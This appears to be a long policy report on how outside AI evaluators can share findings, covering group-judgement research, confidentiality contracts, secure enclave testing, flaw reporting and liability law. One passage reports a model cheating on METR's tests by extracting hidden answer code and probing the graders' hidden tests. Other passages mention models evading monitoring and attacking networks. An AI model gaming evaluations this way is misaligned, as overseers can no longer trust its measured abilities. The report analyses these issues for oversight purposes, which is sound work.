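Gene Rowe and George Wright's review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found that Delphi groups did better than a simple average of separate judgments in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. But the review found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured methods, so its advantage may come from having some structure rather than from its particular steps. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) argues that communication sometimes makes a group's average more accurate and sometimes less, depending on the first estimates and on who has influence.

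Evaluators using the Delphi method would have to share data and methods as well as numbers. A summary that contained only numbers could not solve a hidden profile, because the decisive facts would stay with the people who held them. Anonymity would also be hard to preserve among four evaluators when only one of them works on biology.

An evaluator that has formally recorded "safe" before sharing findings may also defend that verdict instead of reading the new evidence with an open mind. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, students wrote down which candidate they preferred before the discussion, and most groups then chose the candidate who had started with the most support. It would be better for evaluators to record their evidence and a provisional probability first, and give a final verdict only after the exchange.

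Putting the experiments together, the effect of sharing seems to depend on what evaluators share and when:

| | Before the other evaluator has finished | After both have recorded their findings |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | Can start a cascade, and may stop the other evaluator from collecting its own evidence | Reveals disagreement but not its cause, and may make both evaluators overconfident |
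| Evidence and methods | Can direct the other evaluator to something important, but may spread mistakes and narrow the search | Can reveal errors and hidden profiles while preserving the separate results |

An early warning is sometimes worth the loss of independence. If one evaluator discovers that a model is attacking real computers, that evaluator should report it without waiting for the others to finish their assessments.

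### A hypothetical example: two halves of a cyberattack

Two evaluators are testing a hypothetical model before its release, and each must say whether the model could break into a company's network and take it over without human help.

Evaluator A builds a simple target, and the model breaks in from outside in 8 of 10 attempts. The target is a single machine, so the test ends once the model is in. Earlier models could rarely do much after breaking in, so A concludes that this one probably could not complete an attack.

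Evaluator B builds a whole network with stronger outer defences. The model fails in all 10 attempts to get in. As a side check, B gives the model a password for one machine inside the network, and it takes over the rest in 7 of 10 attempts. B points out that the model needed a person to let it in, and also concludes that the model could not complete an attack.

Each conclusion is reasonable on its own evidence, but A has shown that the model can get into a weakly defended network, and B has shown what it can do once inside. If success at the two stages is independent, the model would complete an attack on a network with A's defences and B's internal setup about 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7). That estimate only justifies running a combined test, because the access the model gains by breaking in may be less useful than the password in B's test.

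Now suppose that A finishes first. The arrangement between the evaluators could change both what they find and what they report:

| Arrangement | What happens | Likely report |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Both evaluators collect all their evidence, but nobody puts it together | Two verdicts that the model cannot complete an attack |
| Early sharing of A's verdict | B hears that the model is not capable enough and drops the side check to save time | The same two verdicts, with less evidence behind them |
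| Early sharing of A's evidence | B goes straight to what the model does after getting in, and skips its own test of the outer defences | The model can probably complete an attack |
| Staged sharing | Both evaluators finish, compare results and run a combined test | The model can probably complete an attack, but only on weakly defended networks |

Sharing the verdict early is worse than keeping the evaluators separate, because half of the evidence is then never produced. If they work separately, someone who reads both full reports closely could still notice the problem, though a short summary in a system card might well leave out B's side check.

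Early sharing of the evidence does much better, and it is the quickest way to discover the danger. But B never learns how the model performs against stronger defences, which a company would need to know to protect itself. B also relies on A's test of the first stage. If a bug in A's software had counted failed break-ins as successes, B would have no result of its own to compare with A's.

Staged sharing produces the most accurate answer here, but it requires time for a second conversation and another test. An evaluator with only a few days, as SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra model, may not have time for a separate first stage. It might have to choose between sharing evidence early and not sharing it.

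The exchange could also fail if A and B noticed that they agreed and spent the rest of their meeting on the developer's safeguards. They would be more likely to find the problem if each had to list its unexpected results, including those that did not affect its conclusion.

### From students to expert organisations

Most of these experiments used students who had no special knowledge of the question and little to lose. Evaluators are organisations with specialists, written records and reputations to protect, so the results may not fully apply to them.

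Professional experience can change how people respond to others' verdicts. In *Information Cascades*, Alevy, Haigh and List (2006) ran a cascade experiment with students and traders from the Chicago Board of Trade, and the traders were better at judging the quality of public information. An experienced evaluator may similarly recognize that another evaluator's "safe" verdict rests on a weak test, but only if it knows what the test was.

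Expertise doesn't remove the problem of hidden profiles. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) gave teams of three physicians two hypothetical cases, with some of the information divided among them. Like students, the physicians brought up shared information sooner and more often, and their diagnoses were more accurate when they pooled facts that only one of them had. The team leaders asked more questions than the others and, over time, became more likely to repeat unshared facts. This gives some reason to think a good chair could help a meeting of evaluators.

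Evaluators differ from laboratory groups in other ways too. In cascade experiments, people take turns and see only one-word announcements. Evaluators often work at the same time, are usually few in number, and can publish long reports, so cascades are probably less of a danger to them than the theory suggests, except where they learn of one another's work through a sentence or two in a system card. They also don't have to agree unanimously, which removes some of the pressure that made student groups settle for the most popular candidate.

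The crowd experiments are probably the weakest guide. Twelve students guessing the length of a border make different errors mainly because they know different things about Switzerland. When two evaluators get different scores on the same benchmark, the cause may be a specific mistake that someone can find. The international network's mathematics test is a better guide in that case, because the teams corrected Singapore's score by exchanging code and transcripts, whereas averaging the scores would have kept part of the error.

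Hidden profiles may be the most relevant of these results, because evaluators with different contracts and access are bound to hold different facts. But the students in Stasser and Titus's experiment could mention anything they had read, whereas an evaluator often can't, and its confidentiality agreement is most likely to cover the facts that only it holds.

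## What may evaluators tell each other, and what must stay confidential?

An evaluator's contract with the developer usually determines what it can tell other evaluators. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. The agreements require evaluators to keep almost everything confidential, including what OpenAI tells them, the outputs of unreleased models, their own work and the terms of the contract. Evaluators also need OpenAI's written approval before they publish.

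The excerpts contain no exception for another evaluator, even one that has signed the same contract. Without OpenAI's permission, two evaluators of an unreleased model could not compare their scores or even ask each other what their contracts allow.

These limits don't cover what is already public, what an evaluator knew beforehand or what it worked out without OpenAI's confidential material. Under one excerpt, an evaluator may also publish results from the publicly released version of a model, and most other confidentiality duties end after two years, except those covering trade secrets. Two evaluators could therefore wait for the release, repeat their tests on the public version and compare the results. But OpenAI would already have decided to release the model, and the public version would have protections that OpenAI may have removed from the version they first tested.

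### Trade secrets and the October 2026 negotiations

Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Confidentiality also makes developers more willing to talk. METR has said it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details with outsiders in confidence.

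Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Yet as late as 5 October, both companies were negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke anonymously to Reuters. The companies feared that embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. A third person said that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

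Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

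These replies do not refute much of the original account. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers' reports, and OpenAI's own contract excerpts show that OpenAI had such rights a year earlier.

Anthropic soon agreed to better terms for METR. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted information. That could help readers and other evaluators, because a disputed redaction suggests what evaluators could ask about in their own work.

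SecureBio still needs permission to publish its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. An evaluator in that position has a reason to avoid a dispute over its first report.

### What the evaluators asked for

Evaluators had already published terms of their own. The letter that more than 100 researchers signed on the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture was the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum also produced the AEF-1 standard. By October the letter had more than 200 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It sets five conditions:

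- **Independence:** developers should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make payment depend on what it finds. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
- **Several viewpoints:** each developer should embed more than one organisation, and should encourage evaluators to share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of employees.
- **Transparency:** developers should narrow their non-disclosure agreements and let evaluators speak directly to the board. They may redact published findings only through a time-limited process that protects critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
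- **Protection from retaliation:** an unflattering conclusion should not expose an evaluator to a retaliatory lawsuit or cost it its funding.
- **Access:** evaluators should see what the company's own highly privileged employees can see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and should be able to talk to relevant staff one on one.

The letter asks that evaluators be allowed to share how their conclusions differ, which contracts like OpenAI's can prevent. It doesn't explicitly ask that they be allowed to show each other the evidence, and without it they may never learn why they disagree. The exception for intellectual property also leaves room for the argument Reuters described, since a training method can be both a trade secret and the cause of a risk.

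The signatories include staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio, organisations that would benefit if developers accepted these terms. Many other signatories are academics with less obvious interests in the outcome.

### Can one evaluator work for two rivals?

One measure under discussion in October would have stopped an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A second measure would have had the developer's employees observe embedded teams as they worked.

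A developer could reasonably want such a ban. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025 (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). The investment is not evidence that Goodfire has passed anything on, and it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. But AEF-1 only requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake, and does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator.

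The ban would limit evaluators' ability to compare findings because there are few capable evaluators. Suppose five of them serve four developers. If each evaluator may work for only one developer and every developer gets at least one, three developers will have a single evaluator each, with no other evaluator's findings to compare with its own. The ban would also make it much harder to produce anything like METR's Frontier Risk Report, which drew on confidential evidence from four companies.

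It also wouldn't stop people from changing jobs. Bak-Coleman notes that one contributor to the Frontier Risk Report had recently left OpenAI, one of the companies it covered. A narrower rule could bar one *person* from working inside two developers at once and require a gap between assignments. By November METR had staff inside Anthropic and an agreement to assess OpenAI, so neither company seems to have insisted on a complete ban in METR's case.

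Developers also need to trust the security of whoever receives their information. METR (2026) reports that it tests and audits its own security at least once a year, and that its systems escalate any alert left unresolved for 12 hours. A smaller evaluator may not be able to match this. A contract could name who may receive confidential findings and set a security standard for all of them. Evaluators would then not have to ask the developer's permission each time they shared findings.

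### The evaluator's own secrets

Evaluators also keep secrets, mainly their test questions. If a developer trains a model on the questions, even by accident (researchers call this contamination), the model can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure.

Evaluators can add a distinctive string of text to a published test, which may help show whether a model has trained on it. They can also keep some questions private. If a model scored 85% on the published half of a test and 60% on an equally difficult private half, training on the published questions would be a likely explanation. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* warns that withholding a few questions is not enough, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training material. It concludes that evaluators must withhold a large share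 of a test to reduce the risk substantially, though they still disagree about how large.

Test questions can also leak without anyone publishing them. An evaluator who tests a model over the developer's ordinary connection sends the developer every question in readable form. OpenAI has sometimes agreed not to retain testers' data, but testers have to trust it to keep that agreement.

Giving the questions to a second evaluator exposes them to more people. If evaluator A has tested only OpenAI's models and evaluator B tests models from four companies, including OpenAI, B could reveal A's questions to three more developers by using them. Sharing the questions would also make the two evaluators' errors more alike.

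B usually needs only a good description of A's test. For datasets that are too dangerous to release, the Canadian department recommends explaining how the evaluator created and validated the questions, and including some artificial examples. The same approach would let B see which dangers A's test covers without learning the questions. If their scores conflict, B may need more, but it can start with A's code and transcripts, which is how the international network found the cause of Singapore's low mathematics score.

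A public body could also keep a test private and run it on many companies' models. The US standards agency NIST has started such a programme, using "blind datasets", according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Evaluators would then not need to exchange the test questions, but any mistakes in the test would affect everyone who relied on the results.

### Testing a secret model with secret questions

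The evaluator wants to hide its questions from the developer, and the developer wants to hide its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Whether the evaluator sends over its questions or the developer hands over the weights, only one of the two secrets is protected.

Working on the developer's premises is the most mature arrangement, and METR and Redwood have already done it. Apollo Research has proposed a similar method for studying models' chain of thought during training, in which evaluators would work on developer-controlled machines that limit how quickly data can leave. Both arrangements protect the developer better than the evaluator, whose questions may end up on the developer's equipment. They could still help evaluators share findings, because a second evaluator could inspect the evidence in the same room.

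Secure computation tries to protect both sides at once. Brundage's organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), tried it with Google in the summer of 2026, as MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes. They used an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The test worked roughly like this:

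1. AVERI and Google approved the code that would run inside the enclave. Google could hide proprietary parts of its code if software checks showed that those parts had no way to send the questions out.
2. The hardware produced a cryptographic proof of which code was running.
3. AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's encrypted weights entered the enclave, where the model answered the questions.
4. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers. It graded them and gave Google a confidential report.

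Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions. Neither Google nor its partners published a safety score for the model, so the public learned that the method could work but not how the model performed.

The method has developed quickly but is not ready for most frontier evaluations. A 2024 demonstration involving Anthropic and UK AISI used GPT-2, a small, long-outdated model, and five rows of sample data. The 2026 test used a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but it was the cheapest in its family and fitted on a single chip. The partners could not inspect all of the code, a limit AVERI accepted. Google's services also signed and checked the proof of what was running, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent.

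Encryption added less than 5% to the computing required, according to the chip's maker. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review, which better chips won't make easier. The approach suits fixed lists of questions better than open-ended investigation, because both sides must approve the code in advance.

Two evaluators could in principle use secure computation to compare encrypted lists of flaws and learn only how many flaws appear on both lists, which they need for a capture–recapture estimate. They would first have to describe the flaws in a standard way.

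### Dangerous details and unfixed flaws

Some findings could be used to hurt people outside the company. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons may contain correct instructions, and a report on a jailbreak may show criminals how to use it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends that evaluators withhold such details from the public but consider sending them securely to parties with an established role in safety, such as the developer or a government institute. Dangerous datasets should go only to vetted recipients who need them for a legitimate purpose.

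Flaws in safeguards are harder to handle, because secrecy protects the public only until someone else discovers the flaw. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, researchers who find flaws in general-purpose AI lack legal protection and the infrastructure to share their findings responsibly. As a result, many report nothing, and others tell only one developer.

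Coordinated flaw reporting would address this. In software security, researchers commonly report a flaw privately to the companies it affects, give them time to fix it, and then publish. An AI evaluator could do the same through a shared reporting centre, which would pass the warning to other developers and evaluators. A contract like OpenAI's would restrict such reports because it covers anything the evaluator discovers with an unreleased model. Evaluators would need an explicit exception for serious flaws that might affect other companies.

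The main argument against wide reporting is that any recipient might leak the findings. If each organisation that knows about a jailbreak has a 2% chance of leaking it before the developers fix it, ten organisations have an 18% chance of at least one leak. But most recipients don't need working instructions for the jailbreak. The reporting centre could tell everyone what kind of attack to look for and give the full details only to those who can fix the flaw or must test the fix.

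A deadline for publication would keep developers from delaying a fix indefinitely, but one deadline would not suit every flaw, because a developer can update a model on its own servers but cannot recall one that people have already downloaded. An evaluator may hesitate to receive a report because knowing about a flaw can create legal duties.

More than 400 scientists have signed an open letter proposing a similar arrangement for incidents, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists*. An international body would keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually make it public. The registry would help evaluators learn from past failures, but they would still need a private channel for flaws that developers have not yet fixed.

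### Competition law

Evaluators compete for contracts, so competition law limits what they can discuss. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit agreements that unduly restrict competition. Rivals who tell each other their planned prices can easily break these rules.

Two evaluators can compare safety findings, such as how often a model gave dangerous advice, without revealing what either will bid for its next contract. They should not discuss fees, bids, prospective clients or staff pay. They should also not pass one developer's commercial plans, such as a launch date or a future price, to another developer.

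Acting together against a developer is legally riskier than sharing results. Evaluators can publish recommended contract terms, as the AI Evaluator Forum did, but an agreement to refuse work from any company that rejects those terms could look like an illegal boycott. Evaluators would need legal advice before trying it. An evaluator that withholds an ordinary safety result from other evaluators because of competition law is probably being too cautious.

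### What makes a finding usable?

Even when an evaluator is free to share a result, the number alone may be nearly useless. In June 2026, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR wanted to estimate the model's "50% time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

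The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it used its early submissions to find out about the hidden tests that METR would use to grade it. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. Its estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
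|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

As a simpler example, suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, completing 4 honestly, cheating on 6 and failing 10. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 29% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 50% if cheating counts as success. Only the last way of counting would put tasks of that length within the model's 50% time horizon.

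METR did not consider any of its three estimates robust. If it had told another evaluator only its estimate of 11 hours, and that evaluator had counted cheating as success and got 250 hours, the two might have spent days looking for a fault in their software. With the counting rule and the transcripts, they could have recalculated both figures in the same way and checked whether they agreed about what was cheating. They could also have compared their instructions, since METR believes the exact wording can influence how often a model is seen to cheat.

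METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond other leading systems and could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had given it. A second evaluator would need to know this in case its own conclusion relied on the same scores.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to the review. But METR also wrote that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, though it called the work an excellent step forward.

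Letting a developer block an evaluator's conclusions can do more damage than letting it redact evidence. Readers can often see where evidence was redacted, and the evaluator may be able to explain how much it mattered. If the developer blocks a whole conclusion, other evaluators may never learn that it existed.

Redactions can hinder other evaluators even when they don't affect a report's conclusions. METR's Lucas Sato listed what was missing from its 2025 report on GPT-5, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of the redactions had affected its conclusions. A reader who trusts METR may not need those extracts, but an evaluator checking METR's interpretation would want to see them.

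To be usable by another evaluator, a finding should include at least:

- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were active;
- the purpose of the test and a description of its questions or tasks;
- the prompts, tools and limits on time and attempts;
- the rule for counting successes, including what the evaluator did about cheating, and who or what did the grading;
- the original counts and the uncertainty, since 83 correct answers out of 100 could easily reflect a true rate anywhere from 74% to 89%;
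- everything the conclusion takes from the developer, and any redaction that affects it;
- the evaluator's conflicts of interest.

Much of this list follows the Canadian department's advice on public reporting. The part about the developer's contribution is especially important between evaluators, and METR already does some of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages omitted from Anthropic's public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each conclusion that non-public evidence had informed. A second reviewer could use those marks to decide what to request from Anthropic.

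### Who can receive what?

The Canadian department suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments and evaluation networks, and to developers. The table applies that idea to evaluators whose contracts let them exchange findings. Under terms like those OpenAI published in 2025, an evaluator would need written consent to share most of what it learned from an unreleased model.

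| Information | Another evaluator | A public body | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions and their uncertainty | Yes, once it has recorded its own findings | Yes | Yes |
| Methods, settings and counting rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, without usable attack techniques |
| Full transcripts | Yes, securely or on the developer's premises | Yes, securely | Selected extracts |
| Private test questions | Usually only a description and examples | Only if it needs them to run or check the test | No, while the test is in use |
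| The developer's statements about its safety tests | Yes, if it is bound by the same confidentiality | Yes | Yes, after narrow redactions |
| Model architecture and training methods | Only what a safety finding depends on, preferably on the developer's premises | Only what a safety finding depends on, securely | No, but the evaluator should say if the omission affects its conclusions |
| Unfixed flaws in safeguards | A general warning, with full details only if it must test for the flaw | Yes, if it can help to fix or contain the flaw | After a fix or an agreed deadline |
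| Instructions that could help someone build a weapon | Only vetted specialists who need them | Only vetted specialists who need them | No |
| Customers' personal data | No | Only where the law requires it | No |
| Future prices, bids and prospective clients | No | Only if an authority lawfully requests them | No |

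## Who is liable when evaluators rely on one another?

An evaluator that shares a finding may owe a duty of care to whoever relies on it, and an evaluator that receives a warning may be legally required to act on it. No court appears to have decided either point for an outside evaluator of an AI system. The nearest guidance comes from cases about accountants, banks and product certifiers.

### To whom does an evaluator owe care?

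The simplest duty comes from the evaluator's contract with the developer. If an evaluator promises to test a model's safeguards with reasonable skill but tests them carelessly, the developer can sue for its own losses. Someone the model later harms is not a party to that contract and usually can't enforce it.

A person who relied on the evaluator's report may have a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which means giving false information through a lack of reasonable care. Courts have kept this claim narrow. In Ultramares v. Touche (1931), accountants certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer that was in fact insolvent. They supplied 32 copies for the importer to show to lenders and others. A firm that had lent the importer money sued the accountants. New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim, warning of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time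 to an indeterminate class".

Section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, is somewhat more generous. It covers financial loss to a limited group of people if the writer of a report intends to guide them in a particular kind of transaction, or knows that the client intends to. The writer need not know their names, according to a comment on the section that the court quoted in *Pahre v. Auditor of State*. But a reader outside that group has no claim. In a Massachusetts case excerpted in *Economic Harm*, the investor Nycal bought a stake in a company, allegedly because of KPMG's audit report, and the company later filed for bankruptcy. Nycal lost under section 552 because KPMG had not known of the planned purchase when it reported.

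English courts have reached similar results. In Caparo Industries v Dickman (1990), an investor bought a company whose audited accounts allegedly showed a profit when it had made a loss. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed the investor no duty of care, because the purpose of a legally required audit is to help existing shareholders supervise the directors. The judges considered whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the two sides had a close enough relationship, and whether a duty would be fair.

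Those cases concerned money, but an AI system could also contribute to physical injury, for which courts more readily find a duty. Under section 324A of the Restatement, someone who provides a service to one party can be liable for physical harm to another. The provider must have been careless in a service that it should have recognised as necessary to protect other people. In addition, at least one of these must be true:

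- the carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- the provider had taken over a duty that its client owed to the victim;
- the harm happened because the client or the victim relied on the service.

An evaluator might meet the last condition if a developer cancelled its own safeguard tests because the evaluator had agreed to run them. In Perrett v Collins (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a home-built aircraft owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when it crashed.

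How evaluators share findings could therefore affect what they owe each other. If evaluator A publishes a score and evaluator B reads it, B is much like the investor in Caparo. If A sends B a report, knowing that B will use it to advise on a release, B belongs to a small, known group and has a stronger claim for financial loss. Dividing the work can also create reliance, since B may drop its cybersecurity tests if A promises to do them. A can reduce its risk of liability by stating what it has not checked, although a disclaimer to B would not necessarily bind an injured member of the public.

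### Reliance and red flags at WorldCom

An evaluator that used another's finding in good faith can argue that it reasonably trusted an expert. The limits of that defence came up in litigation over WorldCom, an American telephone company that hid operating costs by recording them as investments. Investment banks had sold $16.9 billion of WorldCom's bonds to the public in 2000 and 2001, relying on work by the company's auditor, Arthur Andersen. Under the Securities Act of 1933, such banks are liable for false statements in the offering documents unless they can prove a defence.

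For audited figures, a bank must show that it neither doubted them nor had reasonable grounds to. For unaudited figures, it must also show that it made a reasonable investigation. The banks in *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2004) asked the court to rule in their favour without a trial, but it refused on the main accounting issues.

The dispute was partly about "red flags", which the court defined as "any information that strips a defendant of his confidence" in the audited figures, as quoted in Proskauer's *In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*. WorldCom's largest operating cost was a much smaller share of revenue than it was at its closest competitors, AT&T and Sprint. The banks argued that an audited figure could never be a red flag and that nobody else had seen signs of fraud in this public information. The court held that a jury could still find that a prudent person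 who knew the industry would have investigated.

The banks knew that the personal fortune of WorldCom's chief executive, Bernie Ebbers, depended heavily on the company's share price. The court held that a motive and an opportunity to cheat were not sufficient grounds for suspicion without some reason to believe that he would. By analogy, an evaluator wouldn't have to disbelieve a developer's documents merely because the developer would profit from a release. A conflicting test result from another evaluator would be a much better reason to doubt them.

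Andersen had given the banks "comfort letters" on the unaudited quarterly figures, based on a review more limited than an audit. The court considered the letters important evidence but not a complete defence. There was also evidence that the banks had privately lowered their own ratings of WorldCom's credit and tried to limit their potential losses as its lenders. An evaluator would face a similar difficulty if its report left out doubts that its staff had expressed in internal messages.

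The court did not expect the banks to repeat the audit, but if they found a red flag, they had to make enough inquiries to satisfy themselves. If they were still unsatisfied, they could demand disclosure, withdraw, or accept the risk of liability.

The ruling left a jury to decide fault, and the banks then settled for billions of dollars. The statute also made the banks prove their defence, whereas people suing an AI evaluator for ordinary negligence would normally have to prove that the evaluator had been careless.

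### TÜV Rheinland and the missing gel

European law required breast implants to be checked by a "notified body", an outside organisation that a government has authorised to assess manufacturers. The French company PIP (Poly Implant Prothèse) chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with unapproved silicone instead of the authorised gel, Nusil. French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month.

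With the manufacturer, PIP, insolvent, thousands of women sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. TÜV replied that PIP had deceived it with extensive documentation and that its job was to verify procedures, not to test finished implants (TÜV Rheinland, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, 2023). The criminal courts had agreed that TÜV was a victim of the fraud.

One of the women, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that TÜV would have discovered the truth by reading PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. Its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that notified bodies have no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, but must take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations if they have evidence that a device may not comply. The court left it to national law to determine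 when patients could claim damages.

National courts then reached opposite results. German courts dismissed claims in more than 240 decisions, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023). A French appeal court upheld TÜV's liability in 2021. It accepted 13,456 claims but rejected 6,205 others because the documents did not show that the women had the certified model, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021).

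In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, agreed that TÜV was at fault. The decisive evidence was in PIP's records. PIP had deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its database but left the entries for Nusil accurate. These showed that it bought no Nusil in 2004, when it made about 20,000 of the implants. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department in several audits from November 2004 but did not act on the discrepancy. Asking the supplier would have confirmed the discrepancy, and a surprise visit would have exposed the fraud, because employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming.

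The court rejected the appeal court's order that TÜV pay for all the harm since 2001, because the auditors could not have noticed a discrepancy before it existed. It sent that part of the case to another appeal court. Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* reports that in January 2026 a French commercial court ordered TÜV to pay 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each, and that their lawyer expects these to be the first of a series of final awards.

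The red flag at WorldCom came from comparing its costs with its competitors', and the one at PIP came from comparing its gel purchases with the number of implants. Evaluators that exchange findings will make many more such comparisons. For example, if a developer has given two evaluators different accounts of the same safeguard test, both will have a reason to ask for the records once they share what they were told.

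### Why might an evaluator prefer not to know?

If evidence of a problem creates a duty to investigate, an evaluator can try to avoid the duty by avoiding the evidence. TÜV argued along these lines in France, saying that only facts it knew could count as warnings. American authorities had refused to approve PIP's silicone implants in 2000, but TÜV said nobody had sent it the decision. British authorities had told German health authorities about ruptures, but TÜV said this did not count as a warning to it either. The Cour de cassation did not have to decide whether this defence was valid, because the purchase records were enough to establish fault.

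An AI evaluator could face the same temptation. Suppose A writes to B, the day before a release, that the model may be able to evade the developer's monitoring. B has finished its four days of testing and no longer has access to the model. The warning is written evidence that A acted responsibly, which could make evaluators eager to send such warnings. But it is also evidence that B knew of a danger it did not examine, so B's lawyer may well advise it to read only published reports in future.

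Developers have a similar incentive. The ALI Adviser published an argument that the threat of lawsuits discourages frontier developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. The proposed remedy is regulation that gives government institutions or neutral experts the power to investigate. That remedy will work less well if the experts also have a legal reason to avoid information.

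Courts can weaken this incentive by judging evaluators on what they should have known. The WorldCom court relied on a 1968 decision, Escott v. BarChris, in which the bankers had asked the company sensible questions but hardly checked the answers. The judge reasoned that if bankers could take management's word, their involvement would give investors no additional protection. A professional standard for AI evaluators could likewise make exchanging findings part of reasonable care. An evaluator would then gain nothing by refusing to receive a warning, because the refusal could be evidence of negligence.

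The standard should also specify what B has to do when it receives a warning. B could record the warning, ask A for the evidence, question the developer, and state in its report if the matter remained unresolved. It could do most of this in a few hours, even without access to the model. If taking these steps normally protected B from a negligence claim, receiving a warning would be much less risky. The standard would need to discourage A from sending dozens of vague warnings to protect itself, for example by requiring each one to identify the evidence and the conclusion it puts in doubt.

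### Who pays if the developer cannot?

Suppose an AI system causes a $100 million loss. A court finds the developer 70% at fault and evaluators A, B and C, who were all careless, 10% at fault each. The developer is insolvent and uninsured.

Under joint and several liability, the victims can recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties. They might collect $100 million from A, which could then seek contribution from B and C. Under proportionate liability, each evaluator pays only its own 10%. American states differ on which rule applies, and many combine the two. English courts generally apply joint and several liability when several parties cause the same damage.

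| What the evaluators can afford | Joint and several liability | Proportionate liability |
|---|---|---|
| All can pay in full | About $33.3 million each; victims receive $100 million | $10 million each; victims receive $30 million |
| C is also insolvent | A and B pay $50 million each; victims receive $100 million | A and B pay $10 million each; victims receive $20 million |
| Each has only $20 million | $20 million each; victims receive $60 million | $10 million each; victims receive $30 million |

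The figures for joint and several liability assume that the evaluators eventually divide the damages according to their relative fault. The rule protects victims better but can leave a careless evaluator paying far more than its share of the harm. A $33.3 million bill would be about 67 times the fee of an evaluator that had charged $500,000. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where independent assessment is most valuable.

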